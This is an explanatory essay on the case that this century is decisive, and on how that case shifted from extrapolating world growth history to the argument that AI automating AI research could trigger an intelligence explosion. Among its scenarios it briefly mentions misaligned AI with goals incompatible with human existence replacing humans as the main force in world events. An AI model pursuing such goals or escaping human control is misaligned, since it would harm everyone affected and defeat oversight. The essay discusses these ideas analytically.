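# How automated AI research replaced world growth history in the case for a decisive century

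## What it means to call this century decisive

To call this century decisive is to claim that what happens in it will shape the long-run future more than what happens in any other century. Versions of this claim predate the current interest in AI. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", a phrase philosophers still use for the idea. He meant a dangerous period that humanity might not survive, and after which its descendants could spread through the galaxy. William MacAskill notes in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) that Parfit asserted this in print without arguing for it. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put numbers on a version of the claim in *The Most Important Century*, a series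 on his blog, Cold Takes.

Around 2020 and 2021, defenders of the claim supported it partly with ten thousand years of accelerating world growth, which David Roodman, also of Open Philanthropy, had projected forward to an explosion around 2047. By 2025 and 2026, they relied mainly on the argument that AI systems that do AI research would speed up their own improvement. The change matters because the two arguments can fail separately. Better estimates of ancient populations could weaken the growth argument without affecting the AI argument, which depends on what happens inside a handful of AI companies.

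### Karnofsky's two-part claim

Karnofsky thought there was a good chance that people will develop technologies this century that cause humans as they are now to stop being "the main force in world events", and that whatever replaces them will build very stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. His candidates for the replacement are digital people (conscious minds that run as software) and misaligned AI (AI whose own objectives are incompatible with human existence). He found it very unclear whether any of this would be good. It could go many different ways, and people alive now have a chance to affect the outcome.

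A supplementary post, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, treats the two parts as separate senses of the phrase. In the weaker sense, this is the most important century for humans because it offers them their best opportunity to influence a future that will no longer be theirs. Other species may have had their own most important century, which for chimpanzees may have been one in which humans were emerging. The stronger sense covers all intelligent life in the galaxy and requires lock-in, meaning that an outcome, such as a set of values or a distribution of power, persists for a very long time once settled.

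An obvious objection is that earlier centuries shaped this one and so had already decided whatever it decides. Karnofsky replies in a footnote that the effects of those earlier actions were chaotic and unpredictable, whereas people close to the transition can act on it with some idea of the result. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the meaning of "important" to include deliberate influence as well as consequences.

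Karnofsky put little weight on the word "most" in "most important century." He described the phrase as a wake-up call, and said he would still consider the series right in substance if he was right about the technology but wrong about "most important," since something more remarkable might happen in five billion years.

### The philosophers' version

The superlative matters to MacAskill because he wants to know whether someone who cares about the very long run should spend money now or invest it for later generations to spend. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now is better only if the present offers unusually good opportunities. He therefore defines how influential a time is by how much expected good (good weighted by its probability) a unit of resources can do if spent directly then rather than invested. The hinge-of-history claim,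 as he states it, is that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

MacAskill's definition of an influential time depends partly on what people know. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the entire human future but no way of knowing it. In MacAskill's terms, that person lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. By the same reasoning, this century could meet both parts of Karnofsky's definition but not MacAskill's if nobody alive could tell which actions would help.

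He describes two worldviews that might lead someone to the claim. On the Time of Perils view, which takes its name from the astronomer Carl Sagan, technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself, and the danger will pass within a few centuries as people become wise enough to handle it or settle other planets. On the Value Lock-In view, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, some technology will let the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely, and that technology is most likely to be AI that exceeds human intelligence. Karnofsky's second part is a claim about lock-in.

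MacAskill concluded that the hinge claim is probably false, largely because any given group of people is so unlikely in advance to be the most influential one. He thought the best argument for the claim was rapid growth. When technology advances quickly, civilization passes through more possible inventions per century, so it is more likely to reach one that settles the future. But he added that this argument cannot distinguish the present century from the next few, which his question about spending and investing requires.

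In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) objects to MacAskill's definition because it assumes an astronomical number of future people. Anyone who knew the claim to be true would therefore know that humanity was going to survive, and so would see no urgency in preventing extinction. Parfit meant nearly the opposite. Mogensen also finds it hard to separate spending from investing, because MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count a lasting change in a society's values as direct spending. These are good objections. The broader wording is safer for an argument about AI, since extinction this century would shape the long-run future as much as anything could.

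### The 2021 chain of probabilities

Karnofsky set out the forecast in *Forecasting transformative AI*, the series instalment about the burden of proof. The forecast has three steps, and each later step is conditional on the ones before it. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and mainly had in mind what he called PASTA, AI that automates the human work behind scientific and technological advance. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

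| Step | Karnofsky's probability in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives by 2100 | about 2/3 | about 67% |
| Soon afterwards, humans are no longer the main force in world events | at least 1/2 | at least about 33% |
| Whatever is the main force can create a stable galaxy-wide civilization | at least 1/2 | at least about 17% |

The whole chain comes to about one sixth. Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another" at 15 to 30 percent, and a footnote ties that range to the last two steps of the chain. The range reflects two senses of the phrase, not a margin of error around a single estimate. Its bottom is roughly the one sixth for the stronger sense, and its top is a little below the one third for the weaker sense. He described the numbers as rough.

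Because the steps are multiplied together, changing the probability of any one of them changes the result in proportion. A separate Open Philanthropy analysis, based on little more than how long and how hard people had been trying to build AI, gave a best guess of 20 percent for human-level general AI by 2100. Using 20 percent instead of two thirds, and leaving the other steps unchanged, lowers the overall probability to 5 percent.

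Karnofsky supported the three steps with different kinds of evidence. For the first he relied mainly on "biological anchors", a method that forecasts AI by comparing the computation needed to train it with the computation done by human brains and by evolution. He used the growth record, meaning estimates of world population and output over the last ten thousand years or more, to answer a particular doubt and not to derive the two-thirds figure. The doubt was that PASTA might push economic growth to 100 percent a year or more, when it has been a few percent a year for two centuries, and the world doesn't change that fast. He replied that over all of history growth has mostly accelerated. He said he offered the projection as a perspective on the burden of proof and not as his main forecast.

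A related calculation in Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* does not assume that growth accelerates. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Growth at the present rate can therefore last for perhaps eighty more centuries at most, which is a short and unusual period of history. This century is special only as one of the eighty or so in that period.

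The main support for the second step came from economic theory, in which a technology that automates the production of ideas leads to explosive growth. The growth record was secondary evidence that something similar had happened before. In *A note on historical economic growth*, another Cold Takes post, Karnofsky wrote that if the acceleration in the record turned out to be an illusion, his conclusions would still look about right, but the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker.

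The growth record did not support the third step, because growth in world output, however fast, is not evidence either way about whether the values of whoever prevails will last for a billion years. Karnofsky argued separately that they would. For example, he suggested that the designers of a virtual world could make it reset whenever its society began to drift. He later listed lock-in among the weak points of the series.

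### Growth, feedback and software

A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year, and its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. For small growth rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage. Income per person in the richest economies has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since 1900, which means it has doubled about every 35 years. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30 percent a year, which would double output in less than three years.

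Exponential growth has a constant rate and doubling time, while in hyperbolic growth the rate rises as the quantity grows. Suppose two quantities start at 100 and both take 20 years to reach 200. The exponential one keeps doubling every 20 years, while the hyperbolic one takes half as long for each doubling as for the one before.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
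| 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 30 | 283 | 400 |
| 35 | 336 | 800 |
| 37.5 | 367 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 400 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic doublings take 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 years and so on. However many of them there are, they never add up to more than 40 years, so the curve passes every finite height before year 40. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), covers both kinds of growth with one equation:

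dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is the growing quantity, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and k is a constant. Growth is exponential when p is 1 and slower when p is between 0 and 1. When p is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date (in the table p is 2). Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. People usually believe that the equation fits for a while and then some limit flattens the curve, but if that limit is many orders of magnitude away, an enormous amount can change first.

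The standard explanation for hyperbolic growth is a feedback loop, in which a process produces more of its own inputs. Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* gives a toy example in which two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the food supply, which brings it to 8 units and supports 8 people. Each of those 8 then has an idea that multiplies the supply by 1.5, and together these ideas raise it to 205 units. In Karnofsky's account, the real loop between ideas, output and population broke a couple of centuries ago, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so more output made people richer instead of increasing the population.

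*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) points out that a feedback loop does not have to accelerate. In its example, 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output, 2 units, goes back in, so inputs grow by 1 percent. If inputs reach 400 and output doubles to 40, then 4 units go back in and growth is still 1 percent. If output rises only to 30, growth falls to 0.75 percent, and if output rises to 60, growth increases to 1.5 percent. Growth speeds up only if output more than doubles each time inputs double. Diminishing returns work against this, because people find the easy ideas first and each further gain takes more effort. Human population still met the condition on average for a long time. Its first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,100 years, and the one that ended in 2000 took 40.

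The newer argument applies the same reasoning to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of progress, compute and software. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. Software here means the algorithms, data and methods that determine what AI can do on given chips. Davidson and colleagues measure software in doublings. An improvement counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as halving the cost of running the AI. After one doubling, a company with enough chips for 1,000 copies of an AI researcher could run 2,000 on the same chips and set them all to work on the next improvement.

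Diminishing returns apply here too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy, one-time gains that AI researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from web training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. If the loop overcomes diminishing returns, progress could be very fast, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years. Chan and colleagues focus on software partly because its loop is so short. A developer can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

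## World growth history as evidence for a coming acceleration

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings in the growth record probably took thousands of years. In the older argument for a coming acceleration, this shortening is a pattern with a known cause. The argument also covers why the pattern stopped more than a century ago and whether AI could start it again.

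### More people, more ideas

The standard explanation for why growth accelerated comes from the economist Michael Kremer, whose *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. When farming improves, more children survive, until each person is about as poor as before. The second is that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. A farmer can copy the design of a neighbour's plough, for example, and the neighbour can still use it. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use what any of them invents. Together, the assumptions imply that population grows at a rate proportional to its size, so doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate.

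Each half has some evidence. Ashraf and Galor (2011) found that in the centuries up to 1500, better technology and more productive land had no statistically detectable effect on income per person, as Malthus would have predicted. For the link from population to invention, Kremer compared five regions that had no contact with one another. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but something other than population may have produced it. Tom Davidson noted in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that Eurasia started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which might be enough to explain why farming didn't begin in Australia first.

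In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) uses an example to show why such a loop accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. Doubling technology makes both copies twice as productive, so output rises to four units a year. In the next generation, people have four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. Every input has tripled, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed constant, growth would not have sped up in this way.

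The loop broke in the richest countries around 1880, when birth rates fell in what demographers call the demographic transition. Davidson thinks this is probably why growth stopped accelerating. He also considered whether the cause was that ideas became harder to find in the twentieth century. He found that in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating even with ideas as hard to find as they have been, if population had kept responding to output. He still considers it reasonable to be unsure about the cause.

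AI that could do people's work would restore the loop. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any task a human worker can, at lower cost. A society could then expand its workforce by spending output on robots. The robots would produce more ideas, and those ideas would raise output further. The models that describe growth before 1880 would apply again. Davidson says nobody should trust those models about this century unless AI systems can replace human workers. The growth record might therefore indicate what such AI would do to the economy, but not when anyone will build it.

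### Roodman's equation

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted the accelerating pattern to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In its simplest form the equation is:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is gross world product, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. The equation is the same as Ord's with p equal to 1 + B, so any B above 0 makes growth hyperbolic. Kremer's theory predicts a B of 1 for population. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for output is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

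With B at 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each doubling then takes about 68 percent as long as the one before, so doubling times shrink by about a third. However many doublings follow, together they never take more than about 3.2 times as long as the first, because 1 / (1 − 0.683) is about 3.2. Starting from the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the rule gives these dates:

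| Output, as a multiple of its level in 2000 | Years the doubling takes | Year it ends | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 2019 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 13 | 2032 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 8.9 | 2041 | 8.1% |
| 16 | 6.1 | 2047 | 12% |
| 32 | 4.1 | 2051 | 18% |
| no finite value | 60 in all | 2060 | no finite value |

Roodman's median date for the explosion is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. He reposted the paper online in May 2026, still dated June 2020 and with the same median. His date is 13 years earlier than the one in the table because his curve is fitted to twelve thousand years of data, and growth since 2000 has been slower than the curve. For output to explode in 2047, it would have to double between 2019 and about 2028, growing roughly 8 percent a year, more than twice the average of the previous two decades.

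Roodman also wanted to allow for accidents. A plague, or an invention that comes a thousand years early, changes output in its own time and also changes how fast everything grows afterwards. His full equation adds a random term:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The predictable part, in brackets, combines the accelerating growth of the simple equation with a steady gain or loss at the rate δ, which in the fitted model is a small loss. In the random part, dW is a tiny step in a random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the square-root formula because it let him calculate probabilities exactly, but he warns that it may misstate how random history has been.

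Roodman then ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE many times to generate alternative histories. In one of the first twenty runs, output exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't by the year 5000. The median year of explosion was 1527. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit for an equation with four parameters. When the model started from output in 2019, the probability of output never exploding was about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

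That number is only as reliable as the equation, which fits the last two centuries poorly. When Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700 and projected forward, actual output in 1820 lay at the 95th percentile of the simulations. When he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, output was again above the 90th percentile, but since 1990 it has been persistently low relative to the projections. Random shocks should not all push output in the same direction for a century, so Roodman takes the run of high values as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

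The date also depends on the data. When he included estimates going back a million years, the median moved to 2060 with annual figures since 1950, and to 2041 with one figure per decade. The version with annual figures also implied a 98 percent chance that humanity would never have taken off. When he used world population instead of output, the median moved to 2175, probably because birth rates have fallen so much.

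Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the equation leaves out something that starts to matter as output rises, not as a forecast. New inventions take time to spread, for example, and that delay alone rules out a literal infinity, though not enormous growth. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, output shot upwards and then collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is unstable. If every input depends on output, the economy tends to grow ever faster or to shrink, and constant growth appears only when the modeller assumes it. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth, but he takes the possibility of a collapse just as seriously.

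An earlier projection of the same kind has failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this sort of curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date it would reach infinity. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### Separate growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, models two million years of world product as three exponential growth modes (hunting, farming and industry) rather than one smooth curve. Within each mode the economy doubles at a steady pace. Growth speeds up when a faster mode, after starting from almost nothing, becomes large enough to dominate the total.

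Hanson projected the next growth mode from the pattern of earlier ones. When he announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he put the economy's current doubling time at 15 years and wrote that within about 50 years it might move to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years. The later version, which Karnofsky quotes on Cold Takes, projected a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less. Hanson added that even a slow new mode, doubling every two years, would produce twenty doublings in forty years. Twenty doublings would make the economy about a million times larger.

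The projection fell from somewhere between a month and four years to two weeks during revision. With only two past transitions to learn from, it could hardly be precise. Roodman's more basic objection is that he knows of no simple theory in which the present state of an economy determines when the next growth mode arrives. In Hanson's formula, the beginnings of every later revolution already existed two million years ago, and each grew at its own rate until it was large enough to notice.

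Hanson and Roodman agree that growth could become drastically faster this century. Their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they had used independent data. Hanson adapted a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had estimated early output from Kremer's population figures, and Roodman used many of the same figures.

### Davidson's two plausible futures

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. On Roodman's figures, growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the next took about five hundred, so a simple extrapolation puts 30 percent growth decades away. Davidson used Roodman's model to estimate the first year of such growth and got a median of 2043, with an 80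 percent range from 2034 to 2065.

Davidson did not adopt that answer. Of his three arguments that AI could drive explosive growth, only the one about restoring the loop between ideas and output relies heavily on evidence from the distant past. In another, which does not depend on estimates of ancient population, he changed one assumption in the models economists use to explain steady growth since 1900. In those models, extra machines eventually add little because there is nobody left to operate them. If machines can do the operators' jobs too, that limit disappears, and most of the models produce explosive growth with reasonable parameter values. Often it is enough that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large one, can completely replace any worker.

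Davidson's remaining argument is an argument from ignorance. Someone who trusts none of the models still knows that the growth rate has risen a great deal over history, and 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another rise.

Davidson also found good reasons to expect growth to slow. He is about 75 percent confident that growth has been steady since 1900 because ideas have been getting harder to find while a growing population has supplied more people to look for them. The United Nations expects population growth to slow during this century. If the number of researchers also grows more slowly, so will incomes. Without very capable AI, he expects this slowdown.

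Davidson concluded that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible. He put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10 percent. To get this figure, he multiplied a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Roodman's equation alone makes an explosion practically certain, so Davidson was giving the extrapolation little weight. Economists gave it even less weight. In the most thorough survey he could find, every expert was 90 percent confident that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average up to 2100. However, the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI.

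### Can anyone know how fast the ancient world grew?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined where the early population figures come from. For most of the period from 10,000 BCE, Kremer used a historical atlas of world population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades before Kremer's paper. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones's half-joking admission that they sometimes "pulled numbers out of the sky."

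Garfinkel then tested whether the figures, assuming they were accurate, show acceleration before the industrial revolution. He fitted an equation like Roodman's to population from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one observation at a time. The exponent, which is above zero if growth accelerates, was not clearly positive until the data reached about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, it became clearly positive much earlier, but mostly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

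Running the test on the whole of history does not settle the matter either, because a world with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2 percent afterwards would also produce a positive exponent. Roodman showed that accelerating growth fits the record far better than one constant rate for all of history, but Garfinkel proposes a different alternative, in which growth was slow and irregular, went through a single transition over a few centuries around the industrial revolution, and has been fast since. He found this at least as consistent with the evidence as a long-standing hyperbolic trend.

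He gave several reasons for leaning towards a transition, as he believes most economic historians do. The industrial revolution began in Britain, while China made very little technological progress in the same period despite being similarly advanced and having roughly 30 times as many people. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which more people produce more ideas. He also pointed out that before coal, nearly all useful energy came from plants, as food for workers, fodder for animals or wood for fires, which kept output per person under a soft ceiling until fossil fuels removed it.

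Roodman's own check on data quality does not answer the objection, because he scaled all the early output figures together, and the shape of the curve depends on errors that differ from one date to the next. The median date moved only to 2050 when he scaled the figures down and to 2043 when he scaled them up.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, illustrated this in the comments on Garfinkel's post. Suppose population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before the year 0, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But suppose the estimate for the year 0 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500. The same calculation then gives about hundredfold growth for the earlier period, which is believable, so the evidence of acceleration disappears. Christiano provisionally accepted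 that the figure for the year 0 could easily be wrong by that much.

He still preferred continuous acceleration. A model with three separate exponential modes has more parameters to adjust, and he thought it fitted terribly after 1500, the period with the best data. Growth rose over several centuries rather than jumping from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel replied that a transition between modes would look the same if it lasted a few centuries. He added that potatoes and maize from the Americas had caused much of the population growth early in that period, and he saw their arrival as something of a fluke. The best data therefore fit both accounts, and the data that could distinguish between them are close to guesswork.

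Garfinkel accepted Roodman's narrower objection that much of the critique tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer's theory predicts, when a curve with any B above zero reaches infinity. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and thought there was a significant chance that all of them were over. The economic historian Anton Howes added that the gains from each improvement eventually run out. Tractors raise output enormously on the first few hundred farms and less on later ones, until every farm has them. Long-run growth comes from a succession of such improvements, and looks exponential only while new ones keep arriving soon after the old.

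They disagreed less about the future. Garfinkel said that anyone who counts two past jumps in the growth rate should give better than even odds to at least one more. But those odds have no date, and a claim about this century needs one. Roodman's equation gives a date if growth really follows a smooth curve. Christiano got a rougher date by assuming that the wait for the next acceleration depends on how many times output doubles, not how many years pass. Output now doubles about every two decades, so on his assumption another acceleration could come fairly soon, though his answer from history alone was still only "maybe, maybe not".

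### An economist's doubts about 30 percent

Benjamin Jones, an economist who has written on AI and growth, reviewed Davidson's report in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*. He agreed that growth had accelerated, and his argument does not rely on ancient population figures. People need a minimum income to stay alive. If incomes had grown as fast before 1870 as they have since, earlier generations would have been too poor to eat. At 2 percent a year, incomes in 1470 would have been less than a two-thousandth of those in 1870. Incomes must therefore have grown far more slowly for most of history. This is consistent with both a smooth acceleration and a single step, so it does not help to choose between them.

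Jones nevertheless thought growth of 30 percent a year very unlikely, and he objected to using ratios to make it seem possible. The step from 0.3 to 3 percent is a tenfold rise, but early growth was often close to zero, and a rise from zero is infinite as a ratio, which nobody would take to mean that infinite growth is possible. In his view, history has shown that the growth rate can rise by about three percentage points.

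Davidson granted that the ratio is sensitive to the starting rate. He proposed counting only growth rates that had lasted through several doublings of output, which excludes the near-zero rates. He also imagined an economist in 1600 who reasoned as Jones did. Growth had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points by then, so that economist would have wrongly dismissed 3 percent growth. This is a fair reply to someone who calls 30 percent impossible, but, as Davidson said, it is not evidence that 30 percent will happen.

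The rest of the exchange was about what limits an economy, and history gives Jones some support on this point too. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. As farming became more productive, corn became cheap, and farming shrank from about half of the American economy to a couple of percent. When one activity becomes hugely productive, spending moves to things that have not improved, and these limit overall growth. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30 percent a year, yet economic growth has not sped up.

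Jones calculated that if AI did half of all the tasks in the economy and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson got a fourfold rise. The entire difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can substitute some goods for others. Davidson used two thirds, which he understood to be the standard value, while a rise of 50 percent corresponds to about 0.37 in the same formula. At 30 percent growth a year, output quadruples in a little over five years, so even Davidson's figure allows only a short burst of such growth unless AI goes on to take over the remaining tasks. He thought it might, for example by designing robots for physical work.

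By the end they disagreed less about how long such growth could last. Jones found 30 percent growth more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than as a sustained rate, and Davidson agreed that it becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. Another reviewer, the economist Anton Korinek, had suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30 percent a year while the human economy around it did not.

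### If the acceleration were an artefact

Karnofsky's best guess in his Cold Takes note on historical growth was that the record is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. If better data showed that it did not fit, he would replace Roodman's projection with Hanson's. That would still mean a dramatic acceleration this century, with growth reaching fundamental limits a few decades later, possibly in the twenty-second century. He acknowledged that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to arrive on a regular schedule.

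The substitute is weaker than he suggests. Hanson's projection requires growth rates for the farming era and the era before it, and both come from the same sort of early figures as the case for a smooth acceleration. If those figures are too poor to show that acceleration, they are also too poor to time a series of jumps. Garfinkel's looser point, that growth has changed pace before and may do so again, could survive.

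Karnofsky would then have lost some supporting evidence and part of his answer to people who find explosive growth too wild to consider. The theoretical case would be unaffected, because Davidson's changes to standard growth models use no ancient data. Most of the models imply that growth would explode if AI fully automated both research and the production of goods. In a footnote to the same note, Karnofsky wrote that he thought automating research alone would be enough.

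## How the defenders' case changed from 2021 to 2026

The idea of automating research predates 2025. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and in 2021 Karnofsky put research automation at the centre of his series. Between 2021 and 2026 the defenders changed what they expected to accelerate, from world output to the abilities of AI. They also shortened the period, from the rest of the century to a few years. Most of them stopped relying on the growth record, though some still use it.

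### PASTA and the growth record in 2021

In his summary of the series on Cold Takes, Karnofsky gave PASTA the place that a growing population had held in the old loop between resources and ideas. PASTA would automate research in every field, its ideas would make the world richer, and people would spend part of the new wealth on more AI systems. The software feedback loop in the newer argument is narrower and doesn't pass through the wider economy.

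The growth record provided a precedent for this loop and also showed readers that the present is unusual. The world economy's growth since 1950 looks like steady progress on a chart, but it looks like an explosion when the chart covers all of history.

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky sorted his evidence into two groups. The first held estimates of when transformative AI would arrive. A survey of AI researchers implied about a 20 percent chance by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and 70 percent by 2100. Biological anchors gave more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100. The second group, which he kept apart from his forecast, held replies to people who thought the whole idea needed extraordinary proof. It included Roodman's projection and Davidson's report on explosive growth. Karnofsky disclosed that no outside expert had reviewed Roodman's paper, although economists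 had reviewed Davidson's report, which reuses much of it.

The separation was less clear a few months later. In March 2022 Karnofsky emailed a short version of his case to Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, who published it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. Karnofsky listed biological anchors, then expert surveys and the forecasting site Metaculus. He then wrote that "the most naive extrapolations" of economic growth also imply a singularity, or at least a new growth mode, this century, before turning to the arguments about the burden of proof. He couldn't see how anyone would put the probability of transformative AI this century below about one third. That would be within a factor of two of the chance of nuclear war, and he thought transformative AI was at least ten times as likely as a nuclear war to affect the very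 long run.

A few bullet points in an email are weak evidence. Still, the growth record had gone from an answer to sceptics to a sign in its own right, so Karnofsky had not been steadily retreating from it since the series came out.

### A narrower question in 2023

The change is easiest to follow in the work of Tom Davidson, who wrote or co-wrote a text at nearly every stage. In 2021 he asked whether the world economy could grow by 30 percent a year. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also for Open Philanthropy, he asked the narrower question of how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. His median estimate was about three years.

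He began by guessing how much computing a developer would need to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and how much less it would need for AI that can do a fifth of them. Developers get from the smaller amount to the larger by spending more, using better chips and finding better algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms. It also makes the economy richer, which lets developers spend more. Both effects let AI take on the next set of tasks sooner.

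World output accelerates in this model too, but as a result of automation. Davidson used evidence about how much research it had taken to improve chips and algorithms in recent decades, rather than data on ten thousand years of growth.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made a similar argument that June in two interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He used a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping computer chips on their usual pace of doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Economists usually cite this as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. An 18-fold rise is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same period. If AI systems did the research, and each doubling of computing power doubled their number, the workforce would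 grow much faster than the problems got harder.

In 2021 Karnofsky had already named Shulman as a main source of his own thinking, along with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. So Shulman's interviews can't count as a rival argument from outside the discussion.

Shulman also used biology in place of history as evidence that physical growth could be very fast. MacAskill credits him with the argument in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A fruit fly has a brain, moves around and finds its own fuel, and in ideal conditions a fruit fly population can double its mass within a week. With good enough technology, machines that build more machines might therefore multiply about as fast. The argument baffled MacAskill at first, but he has since become quite convinced. The fruit fly example shows that such growth is physically possible,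 which the historical growth record could not do, but it is not evidence about whether or when anyone will build such machines.

### Aschenbrenner, and an idea from 1965

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter on the intelligence explosion, he expects that soon after AI can do the work of AI researchers, companies will be able to run the equivalent of about 100 million automated researchers. These might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He considers several obstacles, including limited computing power for experiments, and concludes that they would probably slow the process but not prevent it.

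Aschenbrenner still uses world growth history in this chapter. Near the end, he reproduces Hanson's sequence of growth modes, from hunting through farming and commerce to industry, and adds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as a possible next one. He thinks the economy might then grow by 30 percent a year or more. By that point, he has already argued that AI progress will explode. That forecast does not depend on growth history, which he uses only as a precedent for the economic consequences.

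He opens the chapter with a passage from Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century.

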